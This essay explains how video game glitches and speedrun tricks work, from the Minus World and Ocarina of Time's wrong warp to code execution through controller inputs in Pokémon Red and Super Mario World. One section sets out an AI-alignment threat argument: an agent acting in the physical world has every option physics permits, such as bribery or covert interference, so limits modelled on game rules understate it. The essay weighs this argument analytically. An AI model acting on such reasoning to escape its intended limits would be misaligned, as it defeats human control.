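# Intended rules and implemented mechanics: what game glitches show about acting in a world without a rulebook

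## Rules, programs and the question about the physical world

A glitch in a video game is behaviour that the program permits but the designers did not intend. One of the best known is in *Super Mario Bros.*, which Nintendo released in 1985. The player steers a character called Mario from left to right through a series of stages. Near the end of the second stage, World 1-2, a brick wall separates the normal exit from a room of pipes that lead to later stages. The designers meant the wall to be solid, but a player can send Mario through it by jumping at it from the right distance and steering away at the right moment.

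Mario can get through the wall because, as TASVideos, a site where players document such tricks, explains, he can sink a little way into a solid block before the program pushes him out. The program pushes him in the opposite direction to the one the player is holding. This works well when a player runs into a wall on the right, because the player is holding right and the push sends Mario left, back into the open. But if the player switches to holding left while Mario is in mid-air and partly inside the bricks, the program pushes him right, deeper into the wall. Once he is deep enough, he can walk out on the far side.

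If Mario enters the first pipe behind the wall before the program has loaded the correct destination, he arrives in an underwater stage headed "World -1", which players call the Minus World. According to Axios' *The Super Mario "glitch" that started it all* (2025), the stage repeats until the player turns off the game, and Shigeru Miyamoto, the game's designer, denied adding it deliberately.

People who race through games collect glitches like this one. Some writers on AI draw a larger lesson from the gap between what a game's designers intended and what its program allows. They think that because the physical world has no designers' rulebook, a capable agent may have far more options there than any game would suggest. Testing that idea requires defining some terms carefully, starting with "rule".

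### Three things called "the rules"

Whether Mario broke the rules depends on the kind of rule. *Intended rules* are what a game's designers meant players to be able and unable to do, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Mario broke the intended rule that bricks are solid. *Implemented mechanics* are what the running program and its hardware do in response to each input. In this game, bricks push Mario away from the direction he steers, and his movement necessarily followed that mechanic. *Agreed rules* hold because participants or authorities accept and enforce them, like a law or a leaderboard's ban on certain tricks. Whether Mario broke an agreed rule depends on who is judging the play.

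The intention behind a brick wall is clear enough, but many other cases are less clear. In *The Rule Book*, a study of rules across all kinds of games, Stenros and Montola (2024) warn that "design intent" is often a convenient fiction, because hundreds of people may work on one game and none of them keeps track of the whole. Miyamoto himself later remarked that the Minus World does not crash the game and so could count as a feature.

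A running program does something exact even in cases nobody cares about. Stenros and Montola print the routine that deals damage to characters in a mobile game, *Friends & Dragons*. It subtracts the full damage from a character's health with no floor at zero, so a character with 5 points left who takes 8 ends on minus 3. Players never see the negative number, because the game removes dead characters from the board, but the code still had to handle the leftover damage somehow.

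A dispute at the 2007 World Cyber Games, a video game tournament, shows how all three kinds of rule can differ. Stenros and Montola retell it from the sociologist T. L. Taylor's fieldwork. In a match of the strategy game *StarCraft*, a Korean player placed a scouting unit on top of an enemy turret that was still being built. The scout was then safe from attack and could watch the enemy's movements. The program allowed the move, the tournament's rules did not forbid it, and some Korean tournaments had explicitly allowed it. After an argument, the referees ruled the move an illegitimate use of a bug and granted the Russian opponent a replay.

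### Chess on a board and chess in a program

A chess set doesn't physically stop a player from sliding a rook diagonally. FIDE, the international chess federation, expects illegal moves and penalizes them. Under *Article 7* of its *Laws of Chess*, the arbiter gives the opponent two extra minutes for a player's first completed illegal move, and the second normally loses the game. Enforcement depends on people. In the preface to the *Laws*, FIDE assumes that arbiters have competence, sound judgement and "absolute objectivity", and appeals to players and federations to accept its approach. Even the position on the board depends on agreement. Stenros and Montola point out that if somebody trips over the table, the players have to restore the earlier position, because a bishop falling to the floor does not count as a move.

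A chess program restricts its players in another way. It computes which moves are legal in the current position and accepts only those, so a rook dragged diagonally returns to its square. The restriction holds without anyone having to know, respect or enforce the rule.

DeLeon (2013), in *Rules in Computer Games Compared to Rules in Traditional Games*, illustrates the difference with two races. In one, a runner has 45 seconds to reach a prize through a maze of tape laid on the ground, and could step over the tape at any time. In the other, the runner has to get through an airport before a plane leaves, and the walls physically block the way, so no referee is needed. DeLeon argues that playing a computer game is mostly like running through the airport. Its rules resemble laws of physics more than laws of society, though philosophers of games dispute whether code is better described as a rulebook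 or as physics.

An illegal move in a chess program is therefore impossible, unless the code is faulty. Suppose a programmer forgets a condition on castling, the joint move of king and rook that chess allows only if neither piece has moved before. The program will then let a player castle with a king that has already moved. No arbiter will add two minutes to the opponent's clock, and play will continue from the new position. The implemented mechanics allow a move that the intended rules forbid. Two friends who have spotted the bug could still agree not to use it, but they would then be relying on each other's honesty, as in the tape maze.

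### Actions, glitches and speedruns

An agent's *action space* is the set of actions open to it in a given state. White has twenty legal moves at the start of a chess game, so White's action space there has twenty members. The controller for *Super Mario Bros.* has eight buttons, counting the four directions, and each is either pressed or not. The player therefore picks one of 2⁸ = 256 combinations about sixty times a second.

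An unmodified controller offers fewer combinations, because a player cannot press left and right together, or up and down together, on its directional pad. The pad has nine possible states and the other four buttons have sixteen, which gives 144 combinations. TASVideos lists tricks, such as braking almost instantly from a run, that need left and right at once. A computer keyboard could supply that input, so the leaderboard's rules ban it.

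A player who passes through the wall in World 1-2 has the same button combinations to choose from as before, but sequences of them are now known to reach more places. "What an agent can do" may mean its inputs or its outcomes, and a short, fixed list of inputs can lead to many outcomes that nobody has foreseen.

A glitch is defined by reference to the designers' intentions, so reading the code is not enough to determine whether something is a glitch. Ricksand, in *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly*, separates glitches from *exploits*, in which a mechanic works as intended but produces an unintended result. In *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* (1998), for example, a player can deliberately get the hero killed so that the program revives him somewhere more convenient. Death works as designed in this case, but the designers probably did not intend players to use it for travel. The distinction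 is hard to draw, and players who race to finish the game vote on which techniques count as glitches.

*Speedrunning* is playing a game to finish it in the shortest possible time, and each attempt is a *speedrun*. Scully-Blaker, in *A Practiced Practice*, measures a speedrun from the first necessary button press to the last. Runners sort their attempts into categories, each with its own agreed rules. In "any%", the player may reach the ending by any route, whatever percentage of the game they have completed, and glitches are normally allowed. A "100%" run typically requires collecting every optional item as well. In "glitchless" runs, players agree to restore some of the intended rules. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the any% record, set on 31 October 2026, is 4 minutes 54.299 seconds, and the glitchless record is 5 minutes 2.685 seconds.

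Runners do not feel bound by what the designers wanted. Hemmingsen (2020), in *Code is Law*, defends them by comparing them to readers, who are free to skip around in a book even though its author meant the chapters to be read in order. Runners in any% still may not modify the hardware or use an outside device to rewrite the console's memory, however much time it would save.

### What a byte can stand for

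Many of the stranger glitches result from how a computer stores data. Memory is a long row of bytes, each with a number called its address. According to TASVideos, *Super Mario Bros.* uses address $7FD (2045 in decimal) to store the world in which the player last ran out of lives.

A byte has eight binary digits, so it holds one of 256 values, from 0 to 255. Adding 1 to 255 gives 0, and subtracting 1 from 0 gives 255, much as a car's mileage counter rolls over. Programmers use this wrapping to represent negative numbers. A byte of 255 can serve as minus 1, because adding 255 to 100 gives 355, which wraps round (355 − 256) to 99. *Super Mario Bros.* stores leftward speeds this way. TASVideos describes a state, which players reach by pressing left and right together, in which Mario's speed keeps flipping between 1 and 255. He shakes on the spot, and the screen begins to scroll with nobody touching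 the controls.

The same byte can stand for a speed, a score or the choice of a picture, depending on which part of the program uses it. This is how the Minus World got its name. Its world number is 36. The program prints a world number by using it to pick a small picture from a table. Picture 5 shows the digit 5, but picture 36 is blank, so the screen shows a space, a hyphen and a 1.

Instructions are also stored as bytes. The processor keeps the address of its next instruction, fetches the byte stored there, carries out the operation that the number stands for, and moves on to the next instruction. On the Nintendo console's processor, 232 means "add one to the counter called X". A byte that holds a score can also contain 232, and if the processor ever fetches that byte as its next instruction, it adds one to X.

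So a player who can arrange the bytes in memory and then make the processor run them can write a program by playing. Fortune (2016) reported that a player had done this by hand in *Super Mario World*, a later game in the series. The player put 331 bytes of instructions into memory and turned the game into *Flappy Bird*.

### The inference about the world

The argument about AI begins with the difference between a game and the place where people play it. A person at a real chessboard, observes Yudkowsky, in *Logical game*, could bribe the opponent, or rearrange the pieces when the opponent is not looking. The moves of chess include nothing of the kind. Arbital's *Real-world domain*, an entry on a website about AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want), has the example of a robotic driver that stops steering, runs a hedge fund and hires a human to drive the car. The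 entry describes reality as the domain "where anything goes so long as it works". Joined to the evidence from glitches, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A game fixes its players' options. The rules of chess determine the legal moves in every position, and skill consists in choosing well among them.
2. Real programs permit more than their designers intended. Even where people wrote every line of the code and meant to confine the player, players have found ways around them.
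3. The physical world has no rulebook. It has laws of physics, which nobody can break, and it has agreed rules such as statutes and customs, which an agent is able to break.
4. So an agent acting in the world has every option that physics permits, and results from games with fixed rules understate what a capable agent could do there.

In a handicap game of chess, the stronger side, often a computer, starts without one of its pieces. The result shows how much missing material better play can make up for when both sides are limited to the moves of chess. If the inference holds, such results are a poor guide to how large a head start would protect people in a contest with an AI system, because the system's options would extend far beyond any list of moves.

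## Game cases: passing walls and skipping stages

The brick wall in World 1-2 is one of the barriers that control where a player can go, and when, in *Super Mario Bros.* Most games have many such barriers, because designers usually want players to reach places, items and events in a certain order. A *sequence break* is reaching one of these without first completing the steps the designers intended. Players of Nintendo's *Metroid* series, in which new equipment opens more of the map, popularised the term in the early 2000s.

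### How a game enforces an order

*The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* enforces the intended order of play in several ways. Its hero, Link, starts as a child and has to collect three Spiritual Stones from three dungeons. The stones open the Door of Time, which leads to the Master Sword. Taking the sword makes Link an adult. He then earns medallions in a series of temples until a bridge appears to the castle of the villain, Ganon.

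The Door of Time is only a barrier. According to Ray's *The Heartbreaking History of Speedrunning in ‘Ocarina of Time’*, a player called Mitijitsu found that a few sideways hops and a jumping attack push Link through it. The player can then skip all three of the child's dungeons. When Link takes the sword, the program plays the usual scene, and afterwards the stones are on their altar even though the player never collected them.

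Games also enforce order with obstacles that a player can only cross with the right item. People who write *randomisers*, modifications that shuffle the locations of a game's items, have had to state this logic explicitly. *We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025) explains that a randomiser for *Hollow Knight* never places an ability behind an obstacle that requires that same ability. Some randomisers also let players say which glitches they can perform. They count those glitches alongside items when working out where the player can go, so they may put an item somewhere that only a glitch can reach.

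The order of stages can also depend on a stored flag, a single binary digit that records whether something has happened. Before creating the bridge to Ganon's castle, *Ocarina of Time* checks the flags for only two medallions, Shadow and Spirit, so players who could beat those two temples with limited equipment skipped the other temples.

In April 2007 a player called Acryte found a way to set the two flags without entering any temple. It starts with a glitch that puts a bottle on the button meant for Link's sword. Whenever a bottle's contents change, the program writes a byte for the new contents into the inventory. With the bottle on the sword's button, the program uses the item on another button to determine where to write the byte. If that item is a broken sword from a long trading quest, the program writes the byte over the medallion flags. The byte for a bottle of milk is 10010011,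 and each 1 that lands on a flag sets it. According to Ray, early records using this trick, in late 2008, were about an hour and twenty minutes, roughly half the previous time.

### A floor 65,536 units away

In the 1996 three-dimensional game *Super Mario 64*, Mario collects stars, and some doors in a castle stay shut until he has enough. Players have found so many ways around the doors that Cook and colleagues list separate speedrun categories for 120, 70, 16, 1 and 0 stars.

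For a while, runs that collected few stars depended on a rabbit. According to TASVideos, the designers meant the rabbit to stay in one part of the castle basement, since Mario cannot open a door while carrying it. But if Mario pressed the rabbit into a door, the rabbit ended up on both sides at once, and he could go round and pick it up there. At the door that requires 30 stars, letting go of the rabbit at the right moment pushed Mario through.

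Players no longer need the rabbit, because Mario can get through the doors by moving very fast. The usual technique is the backwards long jump. The player makes Mario jump while he faces away from a staircase, and pulls the control stick so that he travels backwards into the stairs. He lands almost at once and can jump again. His speed is negative because he is moving backwards, and each further jump increases its size by about 45 to 50%. According to TASVideos, the programmers set no reasonable limit on negative speed.

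The program moves Mario in four steps per frame and checks for collisions at each step. If Mario moves fast enough, he can be in front of a door at one check and behind it at the next.

At much higher speeds, Mario can stand in places where the level has no floor. The program stores each coordinate of his position as a floating-point number, which can include a fraction and be very large, but it converts each one to a 16-bit whole number before searching for a floor beneath him. Sixteen binary digits can hold only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 values, here −32,768 to 32,767, and anything outside that range wraps round as a byte does. Ukikipedia, a wiki about the game's mechanics, gives the example of 40,000, which becomes 40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536.

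Suppose a level has a floor at 1,000 on one axis, and Mario's other coordinates match that floor. The search then works like this:

| Mario's actual position | Position used in the floor search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000.7 | 1,000 | Finds the floor |
| 40,000 | −25,536 | Finds nothing, because the level does not reach that far |
| 66,536.7 | 66,536 − 65,536 = 1,000 | Finds the same floor |
| 132,072.7 | 132,072 − 131,072 = 1,000 | Finds the same floor |

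The level's floors therefore repeat every 65,536 units in each horizontal direction. Players call the copies *parallel universes*.

Enthusiasts have decompiled *Super Mario 64*, reconstructing readable source code from its machine instructions, and that code confirms the explanation. In Super Mario 64 Source's *surface_collision.h File Reference*, a comment on the floor search attributes parallel universes to the conversion of Mario's position to a signed 16-bit number. The same file sets the level boundary at 8,192 units. Within that boundary, the conversion only drops the fractional part of the number, so the programmers had no reason to notice a problem. Super Mario 64 Source's *mario_step.c File Reference* describes a related mismatch in the code that moves Mario through the air, where one check uses the full number and the floor search uses the 16-bit one.

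Mario has to move very fast to reach a copy. The game moves him in four steps per frame and cuts the movement short if a step ends where there is no floor. To complete all four steps, he has to land on a copy each time, so he has to cover 4 × 65,536 = 262,144 units in one frame. Ukikipedia's *Parallel Universe* gives this distance as 2¹⁸. By comparison, when Mario runs while on fire, his speed settles at 32 units per frame.

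Mario has to go from 32 units per frame to more than 262,144, which is 8,192 times as fast, but this takes few jumps because each backwards jump increases his speed by a percentage. He needs 23 jumps if each adds 50% (32 × 1.5²³ is about 359,000), or 25 if each adds 45%. At the ordinary rate of 15 jumps a second, either would take less than two seconds, provided that something in the level keeps bringing him straight back to the ground.

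The pannenkoek2012 Wikia explains that only the floors repeat, because the program uses Mario's real position when it checks for walls. A player can therefore walk across a copy of the floor, over the spot where the real level has a wall, and return to the real level on the other side of that wall.

Players first used such speeds in *tool-assisted speedruns*, which they build frame by frame in an emulator, a program that imitates a console, with saved states and unlimited retries. They then replay the result as a list of button presses. For one such run, a team wanted Mario to pass through the whole depth of the water outside the castle in one frame. According to TASVideos, two members surveyed the area until they found a place on the far side of the lake where he could build up several thousand units of speed. While testing, another member, Tyler Kehne, discovered the *overflow jump*. Once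 Mario is fast enough for parallel universes, this jump can take him quickly to arbitrary locations in a level, so the player can skip whatever lies in between.

Whether any of this works also depends on the console. To calculate how far Mario leans while walking, the program multiplies his speed by 16,384 and converts the result to a 32-bit whole number. Ukikipedia reports that the original Nintendo 64 crashes if the result is too large, which can happen at a speed of about 131,000 (2³¹ ÷ 16,384 = 131,072). That is half the speed needed for a full movement between copies. Nintendo's later versions for the Wii and Wii U do not crash. The implemented mechanics of *Super Mario 64* therefore include the behaviour of the hardware, and reading the game's code is not enough to know what a player can do.

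### From the first dungeon to the last battle

The best-known skip in *Ocarina of Time*, the *wrong warp*, makes the program look up the wrong line in a table. Walls and floors play almost no part in it.

The game has a numbered list of 1,556 lines, each giving an area to load and a place to put Link. An ordinary entrance has four lines in a row, for Link as a child or an adult and for day or night. If the area has special scenes, their lines follow. ZeldaSpeedRuns, a site that documents the game's glitches, explains that the program stores the number of the first line and calculates the others from it. For an ordinary visit, it adds 2 if Link is an adult and 1 if it is night. To play a scene, it adds 4 to skip the ordinary lines, then adds the scene's number.

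The first dungeon is inside a giant tree called the Deku Tree. After Link beats the monster there, a blue light carries him out, and the program sets both an entrance number and a scene number. The player has normally lost control of Link by then, but can keep it by making him backflip into the light and using a bottle and another item at the same time. Opening a door at exactly the right moment then replaces the entrance number with 594, the line for going back into the Deku Tree, but leaves the scene number at 1. The program adds 594 + 4 + 1 and loads line 599.

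Line 599 puts Link inside Ganon's tower as it collapses, just before the final battle. The addition is correct and works for every pair of numbers the designers intended, but the program doesn't check that the entrance and the scene belong together.

Link arrives as a child, without the Master Sword he needs to kill Ganon. But during the battle the program plays a scene in which Ganon knocks the sword out of Link's hand, and the player can then pick it up from the ground even though Link never owned it.

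Temporary flags, such as the one recording whether Link has pressed a switch, also carry over from the tree. The program stores them in the same part of memory for every area, and the trick takes Link out of the tree by a route that does not clear them. If the player has knocked down a certain ladder in the Deku Tree, one of the gates outside the collapsing tower is already open. The warp can also make the game get stuck or crash, because the tower has no scene of its own and the program tries to play whatever its record of the last scene now points to. Whether the game continues normally depends on what is in that part of memory.

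Ray's history gives the record times around the discovery, which players made in February 2012:

| Date | Record | Main skip |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2012 | 54:02 | Door of Time and medallion flags |
| Shortly afterwards | 46:52 | Wrong warp from a later temple to the closing credits |
| April 2012 | 34:59 | Wrong warp from the Deku Tree to the tower |
| Mid-2014 | 18:10 | The same warp, with smaller skips and faster play |
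| September 2018 | 17:04 | The same warp, with a quicker way to get a bottle |

The quicker way to get a bottle came from another number that players could reuse. When Link picks up an item under water, the program stores its number and hands the item over once he surfaces. Running close to a closed chest changes that stored number to minus the number of whatever the chest contains. One chest in the Deku Tree contains item 65, a map, and the program treats −65 as a bottle. Link only has to stand by the chest, leave it shut and go for a swim. (Players found another way to delay the handover, by letting an enemy interrupt Link's celebration.)

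Kotaku Australia reports that completion times fell further, from 16:58 to 12:59, because of a trick that manipulates the game's memory to warp straight to the credits. *Between Invention and Discovery* (Arteche, 2022) reports that by 2022 the best runners finished in just over six minutes, while a typical player took about 25 hours.

### A new glitch after 40 years

Players can still find new glitches in a small and very popular game decades after its release. *SPEEDRUNBENCH* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026), a test of how quickly AI agents can finish games, mentions a glitch that a speedrunner discovered in *Super Mario Bros.* 40 years after the game came out. It cites an April 2026 article from the gaming site Polygon.

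It began with an accidental crash in a different game, *The Lost Levels*, a sequel that Nintendo built on the original. On 13 March 2026 a casual player posted clips of the sequel, and GamesRadar+'s *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game* reports that one of them shows it crashing in its final level. A crash can mean that the program has started reading the wrong part of memory, and speedrunners set out to learn whether they could control what it read. They found that they could, then asked whether the same was possible in the original game. Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* (2026) reports that a leading runner called Kosmic put together a team to find out.

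The team succeeded with a glitch that opens every level in the game, including the ending. It uses arbitrary code execution, the technique that turned *Super Mario World* into *Flappy Bird*. The glitch has had little effect on records so far. According to Kotaku, it takes many pixel-perfect inputs, and using it to skip to the ending is slower than finishing the game normally. Kosmic said the work was mostly about "the achievement of making it possible and solving it".

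This glitch is good evidence that a heavily studied program can still permit things nobody knows about. It is weaker evidence that those things are very useful to someone with a goal, because it gives a player enormous freedom inside the game but does not help them finish it sooner.

### When the program forbids what the designers meant to allow

Programs can also permit less than their designers intended. Version 1.7 of *Minecraft*, a game about exploring and building, introduced an achievement called Adventuring Time for players who visit every biome, or type of landscape, in the game's main world. According to apriiori's blog post on speedrunning rules, *you can't just ban all "unintended game behavior"*, the program's check makes the achievement impossible to earn.

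The check compares the biomes the player has visited with the biomes of the main world. It tests whether the two sets are identical, when it should test whether the first contains the second, so a single visit to any other biome makes the check fail. *Minecraft* has two other worlds, the Nether and the End, and each had its own biome.

Finishing the main world before visiting the others doesn't work either, because the game awards Adventuring Time only to players who already have an achievement from the End, and going there spoils the match. Speedrunners compete to collect every achievement in almost all versions of *Minecraft*, but 1.7 has no such category. The only source for this account, apriiori, allows that some very elaborate workaround may exist.

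The same post describes a smaller problem of this kind. In some versions, a player who scoops up water can see a full bucket on the screen while the program still treats it as empty. The player walks off, tries to pour the water and finds there is none, which can ruin the run.

These cases matter for the inference about the physical world because, if an implementation differs from its design, an agent may find options that nobody planned but may also lack some it was counting on.

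### How players find glitches

Speedrunning communities include *glitch hunters*, who look for new tricks and document them, often without racing themselves. They do much of their work in emulators, which can pause after every frame, show what is in memory and save the complete state of the machine. A hunter can try one input, go back and try another from exactly the same position. Players of *Super Mario 64* have built a program called STROOP to watch the game's memory as it runs. Other hunters read decompiled code to look for checks that do not match.

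Most emulators don't reproduce the Nintendo 64's crash at high speed, according to Ukikipedia, so a trick that works in an emulator may crash a real console.

Cook and colleagues stress that people make tool-assisted runs by hand, without automatic search. Going through a game frame by frame reveals details that nobody would see at normal speed. Players once thought many *Super Mario Bros.* tricks were possible only with tools. Some of those tricks are now part of ordinary runs, either because players got better or because someone found an easier setup.

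Players can also take a long time to find a use for a glitch. Arteche follows the "minimum captures" category of *Super Mario Odyssey* (2017), in which Mario can throw his hat to take control of enemies and objects, and runners try to do this as rarely as possible. The best runs needed 16 captures in November 2017 and only 3 by February 2020. One technique from this period lets Mario climb to any height by repeatedly hitting a nut that has touched water, but the player has only a thirtieth of a second to time each hit. Players discovered it in November 2017 but didn't use it in a run until October 2018. Later routes needed a second controller, which the leading runners learned to operate with their feet.

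A tool-assisted run takes a great many attempts. *HappyLee & Asumeh's Arcade Vs. Super Mario Bros. in 10:00.648* (2026) describes a ten-minute run of the arcade version of the game, which lasts 36,098 frames. To make it, HappyLee and Asumeh went back to a saved state and recorded again 22,110 times, about once for every 1.6 frames of the finished run.

A person playing live cannot go back. Near the end of *Ocarina of Time*, runners could save time by rolling into a falling rock, which flung Link backwards through a door. Ray reports an estimated 8% chance of hitting the rock correctly, so even someone who had played perfectly up to then would usually miss. Eventually the runner Skater82297 worked out how to line Link up reliably, by targeting and untargeting another character on the right frames. Until a later improvement, runs also needed an item that the game dropped only 12% of the time.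 According to Kotaku Australia, one runner spent four years getting the record below 17 minutes.

The tools help glitch hunters a great deal, and they all depend on being able to restore a game to an exact earlier state. An agent in the physical world has no saved state to return to after a mistake. It could practise in a simulation, but the simulation might differ from the real world in a detail that matters, just as an emulator might differ from the original hardware.

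Luck still plays a large part, even with good tools. The wrong warp from the Deku Tree remained the standard route for more than a decade in a category that still bans the later memory tricks. Daniel Baamonde, one of 1,135 people with recorded runs in that category, accidentally found something faster in January 2024. Zelda Dungeon's *Pure Luck (and Glitch Hunting) Shaves Minutes off the Most Competitive Ocarina* traces the discovery to a video Baamonde made in 2017, which had given other glitch hunters ideas.

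## Game cases: running new code through the controller

The wrong warp in *Ocarina of Time* sends Link to the wrong place, but the console still runs only instructions that the game's programmers wrote. *Arbitrary code execution* means making a program run instructions the player has chosen, using only inputs the program accepts.

In *Pokémon Plays Twitch*, Cecil, Liusvaara and Potter describe how they ran new code through the controller at a charity speedrun marathon in January 2015. They started with *Pokémon Red*, a game for Nintendo's handheld Game Boy in which the player catches and trains creatures called Pokémon. They put the cartridge into a Super Game Boy, an adapter that runs Game Boy games on the Super Nintendo, a home console. Eventually, the Super Nintendo was running a program the team had written, which displayed live messages from viewers on the streaming site Twitch. A replay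 device, which sends prepared button presses, had entered all the program's instructions through the controller ports.

### A party of 255

A player can carry up to six Pokémon. The program stores the number in one byte, which the team wanted to be 255. When a player saves the game, the program copies its data to memory on the cartridge. It protects most of the saved values with a checksum, a total that no longer matches if a value changes, but it doesn't protect the number of Pokémon. On the cartridge, that byte happened to be 255 before the first save.

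The team began a save and reset the console 24 frames later. By then the program had written enough for the save to count as valid, but it had not yet replaced the 255. The window for the reset is about 20 milliseconds. A person could time it by hand, but the team instead ran a wire from the replay device to the console's reset line.

*Pokémon Red* lets players reorder their Pokémon by swapping any two in the list. Their records are stored one after another in memory, and each takes up 44 bytes. With 255 Pokémon, the menu offers a tenth, whose record would start 9 × 44 = 396 bytes after the first. That is past the end of the list, in memory that the program uses for other data, including the number of items in the player's bag. When the team swapped the first Pokémon with the tenth, the program copied 44 bytes, each with the value 255, into that memory, which set the number of items in the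 bag to 255.

### Writing a program by throwing things away

Programmers usually write a byte as two hexadecimal (base-16) digits, with the letters A to F standing for 10 to 15. The prefix "0x" marks a number as hexadecimal, so 0x91 is 9 × 16 + 1 = 145.

The bag's list has two bytes for each entry, one for the kind of item and one for the quantity. Tossing 27 of an item lowers the quantity byte by 27, even if that byte is part of something else. Tossing can't change the kind byte, but swapping Pokémon can move the data by an odd number of bytes, which swaps the roles of the kind and quantity bytes. The team could lower the bytes they needed by going back and forth between the two menus.

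For raw material they used the name of the player's rival, which the player chooses at the beginning of the game. They called him R×R× followed by a "PK" symbol. The program stores this as 91 F1 91 F1 E1, and then 50 to mark the end. The team turned these bytes, and some zeros, into instructions for the Game Boy's processor:

| Starting byte | Items tossed | Result | Meaning to the processor |
|---|---|---|---|
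| 0x91 (the letter R) | 27 | 0x76 | Wait for the next frame |
| 0xF1 (the × sign) | 1 | 0xF0 | Load a byte from the place named next |
| 0x00 | 8 | 0xF8 | The place that records the buttons |
| 0x00 | 222 | 0x22 | Store the result and move on one address |
| 0xE1 (the PK symbol) | 20 | 0xCD | Call the routine at the address named next |
| 0x50 (end of the name) | 24 | 0x38 | One half of the address 0xD338 |
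| 0x00 | 45 | 0xD3 | The other half of that address |

The zeros wrap round as they go down, so tossing 8 from 0 leaves 248, or 0xF8.

The team got two more bytes by swapping two entries for the same item. The program merges such entries but allows only 99 in one of them, so it put 99 (0x63) in one and 0x91 in the other. The team tossed 20 from the 99 to get 0x4F and kept the 0x91. Their list of changes adds up to 415 tossed items. They had to choose the order carefully, because some kinds of item can't be tossed and tossing certain others crashes the program. A few kinds crash it just by appearing in the menu.

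The result was a program of 13 bytes:

`76 F0 F8 4F 76 F0 F8 91 22 00 CD 38 D3`

The code waits for a frame, reads which buttons are pressed and saves that value. It waits for another frame, reads the buttons again, subtracts the earlier value from the later one and stores the result. Then it calls address 0xD338, which leads back to the start.

To make the processor run these bytes, the team placed the last two, 38 and D3, where the game keeps the address of a routine for the current map. Those two bytes also complete the call instruction. The game runs the map routine when the player leaves the menu, so when the team closed the menu, the processor jumped to 0xD338. The processor treats a zero as an instruction to do nothing, so it passed through the 41 zeros there, then through part of the player's starting money, which also has no effect as an instruction, and reached the new program.

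### From the Game Boy to the Super Nintendo

The team could now write bytes by pressing buttons. The Super Game Boy cancels left and right if a player presses them together, and does the same with up and down, so one reading of the eight buttons cannot produce every byte. The program therefore subtracts one reading from the next. For example, the byte 48 would require left (32) and right (16) at once. Instead, the team presses right (16) on one frame and up (64) on the next, and the program calculates 64 − 16 = 48.

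The team wrote the new routine into the stretch of zeros, which the processor passes through each time it writes a byte. The processor would therefore have run the unfinished routine and probably crashed. To prevent this, the team first wrote a jump over the space they were about to fill, which left room for 39 bytes.

The 39 bytes used a routine already in *Pokémon Red* to send two commands through the adapter to the Super Nintendo. One writes chosen bytes into the console's memory, and the other makes its processor jump to a chosen address. Both are documented features of the adapter, which responded as its designers intended, so in Ricksand's terms this step is an exploit rather than a glitch.

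The team chose the address where the Super Nintendo records the state of its controllers, so the console's processor began to carry out the button presses themselves as instructions. Four controllers with two bytes each supplied 8 bytes per frame. Three of those had to keep the processor looping in the same place, and the other five were just enough for instructions that write one byte elsewhere in memory. The team used this slow method to install a faster loader, and used that loader to install a faster one still. The table shows how long each method would need for the 47,616 bytes that the team sent at the end:

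| Method | Bytes written per frame | Bytes per second | Time for 47,616 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 13-byte Game Boy program | ½ | 30 | 26 min 27 s |
| Button presses run as instructions | 1 | 60 | 13 min 14 s |
| First loader | 8 | 480 | 1 min 39 s |
| Second loader | 64 | 3,840 | 12 s |

Cecil and colleagues' diagram lists the first loader's speed as 3,840 bytes per second, based on four controllers supplying two bytes each at 60 frames per second. Those numbers multiply to 480 bytes per second. The 3,840 figure is correct for the second loader, which reads all four controllers eight times per frame.

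The project ran from August 2014 to January 2015, and the team knew the machines very well. Other enthusiasts had already turned *Pokémon Red* back into readable code. Liusvaara built a new emulator by combining two existing ones, because neither could imitate both consoles accurately enough.

Even the new emulator got some of the timing wrong. The two consoles run at slightly different speeds, so about once every 56 frames the Game Boy reads the same buttons twice, which can corrupt the byte the team is entering. The team arranged for the repeat to fall on a zero, where it would do no harm, but on the real hardware it came eight frames away from where the emulator had put it. They found the correct timing by trial and error, at about five minutes per attempt. The exploit is therefore evidence of what people can do with a nearly complete description of a system and many attempts.

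### An enemy that Yoshi cannot eat

Hackaday describes how a person can run new code in *Super Mario World* on an original console using Yoshi, a dinosaur that Mario can ride and that eats things with his tongue. Just as Yoshi starts to eat a coin, Mario jumps off and collects it. The program still records that Yoshi has something in his mouth, but the record refers to an empty slot in the list of objects.

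The next object to appear takes over the slot, and the player makes sure it is a Chargin' Chuck, an enemy that Yoshi normally can't eat. When Yoshi swallows Chuck, the program looks for a routine that applies the effect of eating him. The programmers never wrote one because Yoshi wasn't meant to eat Chuck, so the processor jumps to an address that contains no game instructions.

Doomsday31415 explains in *Submission #6432* (2019) that there is no memory at that address. When the processor reads from an address with nothing behind it, it gets whatever value last travelled along its data lines. It runs these leftover values as instructions, and with the right preparation it eventually reaches the controllers' button presses.

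On the way, the processor has to get past an area that would normally send it back. One address there is only partly empty, and the value read there happens to be an instruction that effectively turns off interrupts, so the processor can continue. Doomsday31415 calls this a miracle. Without this hardware accident, this particular wrong jump would not have led to the controllers, however well players understood it.

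Doomsday31415 and two other players used the route in a tool-assisted run that reaches the credits in 41.68 seconds. The run's new instructions take up only three frames of button presses. They restore the processor's normal settings and call the game's own routine for starting the credits. Doomsday31415 also wrote two-frame versions that worked in an emulator, but none worked on a real console.

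At first, people playing by hand used the positions of objects instead. According to freek.dev's *Reprogramming Super Mario World* (2015), the processor runs the table of the objects' horizontal positions as if it were code. The player places turtle shells exactly so that their positions form instructions for changing the game mode, a byte that selects what the program runs. The instructions change it from 0x14 (a normal level) to 0x1C (partway through the credits).

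Players took about a year to go from tool-assisted demonstrations to doing this by hand. Masterjun's *Submission #4156* (2014) presented a run that loads versions of two older games, *Snake* and *Pong*, into *Super Mario World* instead of finishing the game. A replay device performed the run on a real console at a speedrunning marathon in January 2014. Jeffw356 then discovered the shell method in an emulator. In January 2015, SethBling used it on an original console and reached the credits in 5 minutes 59.6 seconds. freek.dev reported that by February another player had finished in under two minutes.

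SethBling later used four controllers, with certain buttons held down to supply the instructions, much as the replay device had done. *Speedrunner 'Beats' Super Mario World Within A Minute* (Key, 2018) gives a time of just over 54 seconds, against a previous record of 1 minute 13 seconds. Kotaku Australia notes that people once thought the trick nearly impossible for a human.

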